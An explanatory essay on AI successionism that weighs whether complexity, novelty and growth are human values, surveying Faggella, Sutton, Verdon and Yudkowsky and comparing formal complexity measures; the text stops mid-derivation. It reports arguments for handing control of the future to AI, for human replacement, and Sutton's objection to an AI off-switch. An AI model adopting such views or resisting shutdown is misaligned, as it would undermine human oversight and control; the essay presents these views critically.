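# Are complexity, novelty and growth human values? A charge against AI successionism

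## What do successionists value, and what are they accused of?

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humans as the beings who steer the future or who give it value. The researcher Andrew Critch named the view. Few people hold it, but Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that those few occupy "stations of great influence". Successionists tend to defend the change by citing complexity, novelty, intelligence and growth, which they think machines might advance much further than humans have.

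Some critics argue that complexity, novelty and growth are tastes that humans evolved, and that successionists mistake them for goods that don't depend on any point of view. If they are right, successionists want roughly what everyone else in the debate wants, which is an AI that pursues the values its makers care about. Alignment usually means making an AI pursue intended values. The term leaves open whose values those are, and most of the dispute is about that question.

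### Steering the future and giving it value

Humans have two roles that an AI might take over. They make the decisions that shape the future, and their experiences, along with those of animals, are the reason the future matters. Someone can be a successionist about either role.

The steering form of successionism is the view that AI systems should make the large decisions. In a mild version, a society with incorruptible AI administrators might govern itself quite differently, but its citizens would still choose what they wanted from government. Many people who would never call themselves successionists could accept that. In the strong version, AIs make those choices too, using their own judgement to decide the course of the world and perhaps of individual lives.

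The replacement form concerns whose experience counts. People who hold it think a universe with only AIs, and no humans or animals left, could still be good, and possibly better than any human future.

A person can accept some of these views and reject others. If a benevolent AI governed ten billion contented people forever, that would be steering without replacement. Someone might also accept that an AI's joys and pains could matter as much as a person's, and still insist that humans decide whether to create such AIs.

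Much of the argument in 2026 has been about who should be in control. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research group Forethought, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs, provided that they are aligned, well tested and able to revise their values through reflection. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. By December the term "handoverism" was in use, and *Being Against Handoverism* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) asks how far the AI companies' actual plans amount to it. It also reports that some people inside those companies disagree, including Boaz Barak, who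 thinks humans should keep control.

The critics' objection applies to people who think the successor would bring something better. It barely applies to Teslo's engineer, who accepts AI rule because the alternatives look worse. That reason involves no claim about complexity or growth.

The kind of successor they have in mind also matters. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), defines successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong even to align AI with human values, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes that definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), but finds the label misleading because it is so narrow that it hides how many people would welcome the end of the species. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject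 AI successionism but still want the biological species to be supplanted by posthumans, by which they mean humans who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. People who want posthumans to be extensions of us say openly that something human should carry over, so critics can't accuse them of disguising human values. That charge applies to those who say the successor need not be an extension of us at all.

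### Who says what

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an AI research firm, has done the most to turn the view into a programme. He holds that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" set the future course of life. That wording comes from a June 2025 news report, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, about a symposium he held. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about a posthuman transition, not about AI as humanity's permanent tool.

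Another invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium followed in September 2025. Vox's account opens with Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, who disagreed with the premise and told the gathering that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. So these events have not been limited to supporters. Faggella himself doesn't welcome every possible successor. The topics of his January 2026 interview with the writer Robert Wright, *AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026), included the traits that would make a successor worthy and the succession scenarios to avoid.

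Faggella uses the word "potentia" for the capacities of living and thinking things, which he wants to see expand without limit. A bat's echolocation and human algebra would each be a small part of it, with most of it still unrealised and much of it perhaps beyond what a human brain could hold. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, presents the case on both sides in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He describes potentia more loosely as the spark of life, and reports that Faggella derives from it a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside.

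Readers disagree about whether the vagueness of "potentia" is a fault. Hostile readers suspect that Faggella coined the word because every established term favours something absurd once it is defined exactly. Friendlier readers say he meant an open process in which life becomes more varied and more capable while individuals keep their individuality, not a quantity to maximise. If they are right, potentia is harder to reduce to a formula, but it also depends on more choices that need justifying, such as the choice to include individuality.

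Richard Sutton instead compares AIs to children. He helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training machines by reward, and received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025. That October, in remarks that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts, he told the Wall Street Journal that parents do not want a button that switches a child off for misbehaving, yet people assume that they should have one for AI. The journalist then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton replied. Elsewhere he divides the history of the universe into ages and places the arrival of AI within it.

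The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison with children before Sutton did, calling future machines our "mind children". Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, presents both men's remarks together in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He also quotes the founding text of effective accelerationism, a movement for speeding up technology. The physicist Guillaume Verdon published that text in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon starts from thermodynamics, describing a tendency of matter to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more free energy. He says the movement's goal is to help that tendency along.

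The evidence for the views of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism repeats the story, citing the Wall Street Journal. Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement, though a single sentence on social media is weak evidence of his considered view.

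Page and Verdon both appeal to where nature is supposedly heading. Sutton mostly denies that humans are special, and says less about what is special. Only Faggella, of these men, offers a standard that a successor could fail to meet.

### Value is complex, and easy to break

Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental values, which people want because they help to get something else. Relief from pain is a terminal value, while money is instrumental for most people. Many things are both. Knowledge is the hard-to-classify case that matters most for successionism, since people pursue it to build bridges and also because they like finding things out.

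The standard example in AI safety is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical, highly capable AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. It wants metal, energy and factories because they lead to paperclips, and it would use human bodies for their atoms for the same reason. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander weighs which traits would make AIs acceptable heirs, and notes that even a paperclip maximizer would want to study physics, if only to build better paperclip machines. But physics has only instrumental value for this AI, so it would have no reason to continue once further research stopped increasing the number of paperclips it could make. Until then, its laboratories might look from outside like the growth of mind that successionists hope for.

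Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very clever mind could have a stupid goal. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal ("final" is his word for terminal). The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely engineers are to produce them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, had already concluded from this way of thinking that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail (*Value is Fragile*, 2009). In his view, the system must also inherit human "metamorals", the standards people use when they revise their morals.

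The essay rests on two claims that readers often confuse. The complexity-of-value thesis is that what humans care about has many independent parts and cannot be reduced to one simple rule. Fragility is the stronger claim that losing even one of certain parts would ruin nearly everything. Yudkowsky has compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone who is ninety per cent the right person.

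He argues that value is fragile by imagining a mind that has every human value except one. Without the requirement that feelings correspond to something real, the mind spends eternity feeling that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, when it has done neither. Without the value humans place on conscious experience, it makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this second mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.) Without boredom, it replays a single excellent experience for ever. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

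Yudkowsky also imagines a successionist who calls human values provincial and pictures a galaxy full of beings quite unlike us, absorbed in goals of their own. He answers that he would be delighted with such a galaxy, and that he would count strange minds pursuing pleasures he cannot understand as a success. He shares what is often called cosmopolitan value, concern for the flourishing of minds however unlike humans. But he tells the successionist, "You want a wonderful and mysterious universe? That's your value." He denies that the strange galaxy would arise unless something worked to bring it about, which a paperclip maximizer would not do.

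That line rests on an argument about improvement. People abandon an old moral rule because some higher standard favours the new one. So anyone who says a successor's values would improve on ours is using a standard they already hold. If that standard disappeared from the world, change would continue but would no longer tend toward anything that person would recognise as better.

The deletions are persuasive evidence of fragility, at least for a mind with enough power to remake everything around it. They are much weaker evidence that most minds would lack the missing items, because they start by assuming those items are missing. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he is mainly delivering the conclusion and that the full defence runs through about three quarters of his earlier blog posts.

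### The charge as an argument

Put together from these materials, the charge against successionism has six steps.

1. Successionists present complexity, novelty and the growth of mind as neutral goods, good from any point of view.
2. No neutral measure picks out what they mean by these words.
3. The preference for these things is a product of human evolution, and most possible minds would lack it.
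4. So complexity, novelty and growth, in the sense successionists intend, are human values.
5. To want a successor that realises these values is to want a successor aligned with them.
6. So successionists and their opponents disagree only about which human values should count.

The steps need different kinds of support. Step 2 is partly mathematical, since complexity has exact definitions and we can work out what scores highest on them. Step 3 combines a claim about the human past with a claim about minds that do not exist yet. Step 5 looks like a matter of definition, but a successionist who thinks it is wrong to align AI with human values is unlikely to accept that.

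Step 1 describes what successionists say, and it fits some of them better than others. It fits Verdon well, who appeals to what the universe favours, and Page, who talks of cosmic evolution. It fits Faggella less clearly. Potentia sounds as impersonal as anything in Verdon, but Faggella's test of a worthy successor is that *you* would gladly prefer it, and "you" is presumably a human being consulting human preferences. His definition therefore seems to include the dependence on human preferences that his critics want to expose. This leaves less for the charge against him to reveal at the start, so it relies more on steps 5 and 6.

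Step 5 also depends less on step 4 than the numbering suggests. Even if the love of growth were not a human value, Faggella would still hold it, want the successor to hold it, and count a successor without it as a failure. Having any standard for successors gives him an interest in what they value. Whether he needs to act on that interest depends on step 3. He could leave the matter alone if nearly every capable mind came to love growth unprompted, but he has an alignment problem if hardly any would.

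The charge is separate from other complaints often made alongside it. Kulveit suggests that successionism spreads because it relieves a tension in people who build AI, who know the arguments that AI is dangerous but would like to be heroes. He expressly leaves aside whether the view is true, and one reader replied that one could tell an equally good story about the spread of AI safety. Kulveit also objects on grounds of legitimacy that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably need force or trickery. That objection doesn't depend on whether complexity is the one true cosmic good, and the six steps could all be sound even if everyone on Earth had voted for succession.

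### Three meanings of "human value"

Everything after step 3 depends on the phrase "human value", which has at least three meanings. A value is human in origin if humans came to hold it through evolution, upbringing or thought. It is human in content if it is about humans, as is the wish that one's grandchildren thrive. It is human in reach if only humans, or minds like theirs, would hold it.

A value can be human in one of these senses but not in another, and both sides of the dispute can easily switch from one sense to another.

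Critics can confuse where a value came from with what it is about. Someone might point out that the taste for novelty developed among foraging primates, and conclude that a successionist who wants a novel universe is really promoting primate concerns. But humans wish that whales would not suffer because of how human sympathy developed, and that wish is still about whales. It would be satisfied just as well in an ocean that no human ever visited again. Faggella's hope for potentia could likewise be human in origin and still have nothing to do with humans.

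Successionists tend to assume that because complexity can be defined without reference to humans, any advanced mind will appreciate it. The paperclip maximizer shows that such a goal may appeal to only one mind. The number of paperclips in the universe can also be defined without reference to humans, but no one expects other minds to converge on maximizing it.

Step 3 combines a claim about where human values came from with a claim about which minds will have them, which makes it easy to infer the second from the first. But if evolution gave humans their love of novelty, it doesn't follow that other minds will lack it. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved similar eyes, with a lens and a retina, because both faced the same problem in using light to see. A love of novelty might also be a solution to a common problem, or it might be a quirk of one lineage. We can't tell which from the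 fact that it evolved. *Value is Fragile* passes over this gap when Yudkowsky says that the standard of improvement would be found in our brains, "and our brains alone". Hardly anyone would dispute that our brains now contain the standard, but "alone" is a claim about every other mind that could exist, and it needs evidence about how minds come to want things.

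## Can complexity be measured without a human deciding what counts?

If complexity were good from any point of view, there ought to be a way to measure it that doesn't depend on who is looking. According to step 2 of the charge, no such measure exists for the kind of complexity successionists care about. Mathematicians and physicists have proposed a good many candidates, and the easiest way to compare them is to try each one on the same four strings, all of them a million bits (zeros and ones) long:

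- a million zeros
- the record of a million tosses of a fair coin
- the first million binary digits of pi
- a very small library, stored as plain text (at eight bits per character, a million bits hold about 20,000 words, enough for some poems, a few proofs and a short story or two)

Almost anyone, successionist or not, would call the library the most complex of the four in any sense worth caring about. The zeros are dull and the coin flips are noise. Pi is a harder case because its digits look like noise but follow from a simple rule. To help successionists, a measure should rank the library highest without anyone having to explain what a library is.

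### Entropy and the shortest program

Claude Shannon's entropy, which dates from 1948, measures how unpredictable a source of messages is. If a source X produces the message x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is the average number of bits per message that an ideal code would use. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, so the source of the million coin flips has an entropy of a million bits. A source that can only produce zeros has an entropy of zero.

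A source that always prints the binary digits of pi also has zero entropy, because the digits are fixed. But someone who didn't recognise them, and simply counted the zeros and ones, would find about half of each and estimate a million bits. Entropy is a property of the source, not the string, so someone has to decide what the source is before the library can have a score.

Kolmogorov complexity avoids that decision. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it:

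K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) = x means that a chosen general-purpose computer U prints x and halts when it runs p.

A program for the zeros only needs the instruction "print 0 a million times". The loop has a fixed length, and the number one million takes about 20 bits to write in binary, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. So the complexity of the zeros is about 20 bits plus a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the complexity of the first million digits of pi is nearly as low. The program for pi also needs about 20 bits to specify where to stop, plus a somewhat larger constant for the method of calculating pi.

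A counting argument shows why the coin flips need about a million bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For ten bits, that is fewer than one string in a thousand. For nearly every record of coin tosses, the shortest program is essentially "print the following" followed by the whole record.

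The library is in between. English is full of patterns, and an ordinary compression program might shrink the text to a third of its size, so the library's complexity is probably below 350,000 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity therefore ranks the coin flips first by a wide margin, then the library, with pi and the zeros nearly tied for last. This ranking works for how hard the strings are to compress, but it is useless for judging what is worth having in a universe. The measure is also called "random complexity" (*Organized Complexity*, 2016).

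### A different computer gives a different answer

The definition mentions a chosen computer, U, and someone has to choose it. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the two resulting complexities of a string never differ by more than a constant:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

C depends on the two languages but not on the string. Suppose a Java program prints the library. A LISP programmer can print it too by writing a translator from Java to LISP and giving it the Java program. The LISP version is longer only by the length of the translator, which is the same for every string.

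For a single string, though, the constant can be as large as anyone likes. Someone who wants the library to look simple can alter how an ordinary general-purpose computer reads programs. If a program starts with 0, the altered machine prints the library and stops. If it starts with 1, the machine ignores that digit and runs the rest as before. It can still compute everything it could before, so it counts as general-purpose, but the library now has a complexity of one bit. The theorem still holds, because C for this pair of machines is roughly the library's original complexity.

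The same trick works for the coin flips or any other string. Grünwald and Vitányi accept this consequence. They write that the theory makes meaningful statements about how complexity grows as strings get longer, but that a statement that one particular string has one particular complexity is "not very meaningful". That is awkward for successionists, because anyone who prefers one future of the universe to another is comparing two single objects.

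Still, critics shouldn't make too much of this. A rigged machine can favour only a few strings, because the counting argument applies to every machine. The constant between two ordinary programming languages is the length of a translator, which is small compared with a long enough string. One could also rule out rigged machines by requiring the machine itself to be simple, although judging its simplicity would mean choosing another machine. In any case, the remaining arbitrariness isn't particularly human.

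Another problem is that no program can calculate K for every string. Chaitin proved that any given formal system of proof has a limit, often only a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds it. Nearly all records of a million coin tosses have a complexity close to a million bits, but nobody could prove this about any particular record. In a blog post called *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson insists on separating mathematical truths from our knowledge of them. Even an uncomputable definition turns loose intuitions, such as "most strings have no pattern", into theorems. He is right that a number nobody can calculate needn't be a matter of opinion. But it would be a poor target for a civilisation, because nobody could check how close the civilisation had come.

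### Measures that try to leave out the noise

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring a string by its logical depth, which is roughly the running time of its shortest program, instead of by that program's length. The exact definition, in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), is that a string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the string, so its running time is the length of the string's most plausible history.

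The coin flips no longer rank highest when we measure depth, because their shortest program just prints them, which is quick. The zeros are quick to produce too. Pi is a little deeper, though a laptop can compute a million binary digits of it in under a second. The library might be extremely deep, if the shortest way to produce those exact poems is to simulate the evolution of a species that writes poetry.

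Nobody knows whether the library is logically deep or shallow. If its shortest program is a compressed copy of the text plus a fast decompressor, it has hardly any depth. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised things have low logical depth because their organisation lies in the length of the program, not its running time.

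Depth has some properties a successionist might like. Bennett proved a "slow growth law": a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In his example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient barely changes the flask's energy but greatly increases its organised complexity. When the bacterium multiplies until the flask is full, the energy changes a lot but the organised complexity hardly changes, because copies of a deep object add almost no depth. By this measure, filling a galaxy with identical copies of one deep mind would add very little to the first copy's depth.

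The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd informally define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. Ay, Müller and Szkoła made this precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008). In their version, a theory of where a string x came from is a probability distribution E over strings. It has a length K(E) and an entropy H(E), which measures how much it leaves to chance. A theory is good if x is a typical outcome of it and K(E) + H(E) is hardly more than K(x). The effective complexity of x is the length of the shortest good theory.

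For the coin flips, the shortest good theory is "any string of a million bits, all equally likely". Ay and colleagues proved that incompressible strings of n bits have an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n, which is 20 bits here. They also proved that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length, so the measure isn't low for everything.

The first difficulty is deciding which features are regularities. Gell-Mann (2001), in *Simplicity and Complexity*, uses neckties as an example. A pattern of repeating stripes takes few words to describe, while a hand-painted tie needs a long description. He leaves out soup stains but admits that a dry cleaner might treat them as the important regularity and the pattern as incidental, so the choice is "to some extent subjective". The formal definition allows for this choice. A scientist may restrict the theories to those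 that explain a property the scientist judges important, such as the value of a physical constant, and the restriction can only raise the score. A linguist and a detective-story fan could give the library different scores without either being wrong.

Sophistication, a closely related measure that goes back to Kolmogorov, can be defined without that choice. It replaces the theory with a set of strings, and is the length of the shortest description of a set in which x is a typical member. A member is typical if, given the set, it has no description shorter than its position in the set. Because no one has to say which features matter, sophistication is the best candidate so far for a neutral measure of structure.

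Sophistication gives almost everything in nature a low score. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) explains why. A short program that involves chance will, with overwhelming probability, print one of its typical outputs, and the set of those outputs has a short description because the program is short. The output is therefore unsophisticated, however intricate it looks. If the universe began in a simple state and has followed simple laws that involve some chance, then the universe as a whole, including its forests and cities, is unsophisticated too.

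Gell-Mann agrees that the laws are simple, but he thinks we are surrounded by effective complexity because of "frozen accidents", chance events with wide and lasting effects. One example is life's use of left-handed amino acids, which seems to be an accident inherited from very early organisms. Without a restriction on theories, that fact could go into the random part of the description, like a coin toss. Gell-Mann counts it as structure because he thinks it is worth explaining. This is good evidence for step 2, because the measure captures the structure people admire only when someone decides what to look for.

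### Cream in coffee

Aaronson and colleagues also tried to measure structure as it appears and disappears. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits above the coffee, and at the end, when the two are evenly mixed. In between, the tendrils of cream would take a long time to describe. Entropy rises throughout, while complexity seems to rise and then fall.

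They simulated this on a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom. In their "interacting" model, each step swapped one cell of cream with a neighbouring cell of coffee. In their simpler "non-interacting" model, every cream particle wandered at random, and any number of particles could share a cell.

To estimate entropy, they compressed the grid with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and recorded the size of the compressed file. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the cells in a square around it. They then sorted the averages into three groups (mostly coffee, mixed, and mostly cream) and compressed the result. This blurring, which physicists call coarse-graining, removes the random speckle and leaves the large shapes.

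In both models, entropy climbed while complexity rose to a peak and then fell, as expected. The peak grew in proportion to the width of the grid, while maximum entropy grew with its area.

Then the researchers found a flaw in their method. Where the blurred image faded smoothly from cream to coffee, some row of cells had to lie on the border between two groups, and small random fluctuations moved its cells back and forth across that border. This made the compressed file larger even though nothing interesting was happening. They repeated the analysis with seven groups instead of three, and moved a cell into its row's majority group if it was only one group away. With these changes, the interacting model's complexity still rose and fell, but the non-interacting model lost nearly all its apparent complexity.

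The second answer can be shown mathematically to be right for the non-interacting model. Its particles wander independently, so each region holds close to the expected number of them. If the blurring is coarse enough, a short formula therefore gives the whole blurred image at any time. The hump of complexity in the first analysis came from the method of measurement. For the interacting model, the rise and fall is still only a numerical finding, because compression gives upper limits on complexity and the researchers had no proof of a lower limit.

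Aaronson and colleagues have a good reason to average over neighbouring cells. Physical influences pass between neighbouring places, so the averaging follows the way the system itself works, and any observer made of ordinary matter would have a reason to blur the coffee that way. They still concede that their metric rests on human intuition and perception, and they ask whether an image blurred to suit the human eye would tell us about the image or about the eye. One could also take the effect of changing the number of groups as proof that complexity depends on how you look at things, since a measure is a bad one if such a change can erase what it measures. But they corrected their method because sorting the averages into groups could create complexity that wasn't in the coffee, and the mathematics of the non-interacting model bore out the corrected result.

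Some measures need no blurring. Light-cone complexity, which Cosma Shalizi and colleagues proposed in 2004, measures how much information a point's past carries about its future. Noise scores low because its past doesn't help to predict its future, and a blank scores low because there is nothing to predict. But Aaronson and colleagues point out that the measure gives slow systems misleadingly high scores. If only one particle of well-mixed coffee moved at each step, almost nothing would change, so the past would predict the future very well and the coffee would score high.

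### Structure for an observer with limited time

Most of these measures assume unlimited computing power, which no human or machine has. A newer one starts from the limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the structure that an observer with a given computing budget can extract from data. Suppose the observer can only use programs that run within time T. Among these, let P* be the program that makes the following total as small as possible:

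|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, which serves as a model of the data X. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best model, |P*|. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to that observer.

Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model just assigns every string the same probability. The output of a good cryptographic random number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and a short key produce all of it, but an observer who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of time can't tell it from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues proved that this output, like coin flips, has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost constant epiplexity.

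More computing power doesn't always reveal more structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells follows a few simple rules, and recognisable objects such as "gliders" appear and travel across it. An observer with unlimited power could run the rules, but one with less power has to learn what gliders are and how they behave, so the better model for that observer is longer.

Researchers can also estimate epiplexity in practice by training a neural network and measuring how far its errors fall before they level off, and how long that takes. Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity correlates with how well a network performs on unfamiliar tasks, and use it to explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they proved only that there is data whose epiplexity grows at least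 as fast as the logarithm of the data's size.

For the four strings, treated as samples from the sources they came from, the measures give roughly these results:

| Measure | Zeros | Coin flips | Pi | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0 | 1,000,000 bits | 0 or about 1,000,000 bits, depending on the assumed source | depends on the assumed source |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 20 bits plus a constant | about 1,000,000 bits | about 20 bits plus a larger constant | probably under 350,000 bits |
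| Logical depth | low | low | modest | very high or low; nobody knows |
| Effective complexity, with no features singled out | low | low | low | unknown |
| Epiplexity | low | low | low | probably highest, by an amount that depends on the observer |

Epiplexity comes closest to the ranking people want, and it does so by naming an observer.

### The absurd maximum

Some critics of successionism ask anyone who says complexity gives the world value to define it, and then imagine a universe with as much of it as possible. The best universe would be structureless noise if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, a thin cloud of gas if it means entropy, and motionless at absolute zero if it means negative entropy, a measure of order. "Intelligence" seems to avoid this problem, but the critics suspect that this is only because no one has defined it precisely enough to find an absurd maximum.

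Bennett's measure has one too. Padding a deep string with zeros hardly changes its depth, so a universe containing one extraordinarily deep string and nothing else would score about as well as the string itself. The string could be a table showing which short computer programs eventually stop, and the universe would get the same score even if nobody existed to read it.

The argument is valid against anyone who treats one of these quantities as the sole fundamental good. On that view, the universe with the most of it would be the best one, and hardly anyone believes that about the gas cloud. A successionist who rejects the gas cloud by saying "that isn't what I meant" must be judging it by some standard other than the definition they offered, and the critics want to know where that standard comes from.

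One reply is that something can be real even if people have no good definition of it. Biologists, for example, don't agree on a definition of life. Defining it as "whatever grows and reproduces" includes fire and excludes mules. Yet bacteria were alive for billions of years before anyone tried to classify them, so life isn't a human invention. Perhaps complexity is also real, and mathematicians just haven't found the right definition yet.

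But some words are hard to define because they do depend on us. No botanist can define "weed" from the plant alone, since a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want. Gell-Mann's dry cleaner example suggests that complexity is more like "weed". However, some of the formal measures agree even though they look nothing alike. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved that a version of sophistication, which is based on description length, almost equals a version of logical depth, which is based on running time. We would expect such agreement if the definitions were converging on something real. But that may not be the thing successionists love, since the intricate things that nature makes score low on sophistication.

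Another reply accepts that complexity depends on an observer but denies that the observer has to be human. Speed is always relative to something, and no one concludes that speed is a human value. The observer in the definition of epiplexity is a time limit, which a person, an octopus or a data centre could have. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

If "neutral" in step 2 means independent of every observer, the step looks right for all the measures proposed so far. If it means independent of *human* observers, the measures don't support the step, and step 4 needs another argument to get from "depends on an observer" to "human".

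This reply creates a problem for successionists, though. If a measure depends on an observer, someone has to pick the observer before using the measure to rank futures. Data full of structure for a slow mind may be trivial for a fast one that can simply run the rules. If humans are the observers, the ranking reflects human limits, and if the successor is the observer, each candidate has its own ranking, so the measure can't decide between them. The measure also doesn't show what any candidate would want. Epiplexity describes what a paperclip maximizer with limited computing power could learn from a library, but not whether it would prefer the library to paper clips.

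Successionists can also deny that they want to maximise anything, as Faggella's friendlier readers do when they interpret potentia as an open process that preserves individuality. Someone can want a forest with taller trees and more species without wanting the one that scores highest on some index. So the absurdity of maximising complexity is no objection to people who want more complexity than there is now, alongside other things.

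They still have to say which process they mean, because tossing a coin forever also keeps producing sequences that nobody has seen before. Researchers who study open-endedness try to exclude cases like this by requiring that an observer can keep learning from what the process produces, but then someone has to choose the observer. The measures also leave out individuality. They all take a string or a source of data as input, and none of them distinguishes structure that belongs to a billion separate lives from structure that belongs to one.

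## Does the history of the universe show that complexity is good?

A successionist who can't define complexity can still point to the history of the universe. The early universe was hot gas, and it now contains stars, forests and computers. Most of this change happened without humans. If the universe has been heading toward complexity for nearly 14 billion years, then people who value complexity might be recognising the direction of the universe, which doesn't depend on human taste.

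For this to work, there has to be a trend, and the trend has to give someone a reason to continue it.

### Sutton's four ages

Richard Sutton divides the history of the universe into ages of particles, stars, replicators and design. Replicators are things that can be copied without anyone understanding how they work. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. Sutton thinks AI begins a new age because it is designed and can itself design.

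Today's AI fits this scheme badly, because engineers train large neural networks on data and understand only part of what results. In earlier slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton even recommends designing only general principles and letting computation and data determine the rest. By his own definition, a mind made that way has something in common with a child.

Those slides have only two ages, distinguished by whether self-replicated or designed things are "most prominent". But gas and stars still make up nearly all the ordinary matter in the universe, so life is prominent only to someone who cares about more than mass. Sutton told Patel that the new age changes where "most of the interesting things" come from, so his sequence already depends on a judgement about what is interesting.

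His argument that succession is inevitable doesn't use the ages. It has four premises: humanity has no unified government or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will eventually gain resources and power. These claims about politics, science and competition could all be true in a universe without earlier ages, and the first could become false if governments cooperated.

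The ages matter more to how Sutton thinks people should feel about succession. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, and said that on this view people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Yet he told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to be proud of AIs as our offspring or horrified by them. If so, the history of the universe doesn't settle how people should feel about succession.

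In the Wall Street Journal remarks excerpted by Slashdot, Sutton called humans the most interesting part of the universe "right now". He said it would be OK for them to go if they were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That judgment requires a standard for better and worse universes, and a list of the universe's ages doesn't provide one. Patel made a similar point about change: the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both great changes, and someone living in tsarist Russia would have wanted to know which kind was being proposed before supporting it.

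Earlier proponents of the argument were more open about their values. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), described matter becoming more complex and more conscious until it converges on an "Omega Point", which he identified with God. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, used the name "Cosmists" in *The Artilect War* (2005) for people who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, presented joy, growth and choice as his basic values in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), rather than as conclusions from physics.

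### Does physics favour intelligence?

Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, offers a version that relies more on physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and turns it into more entropy. On this account, life spreads because more organisms use up free energy faster, and the same process should favour intelligence because it finds patterns that lead to more resources. Verdon and bayeslord want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

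They cite the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. It starts from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−Q/T)

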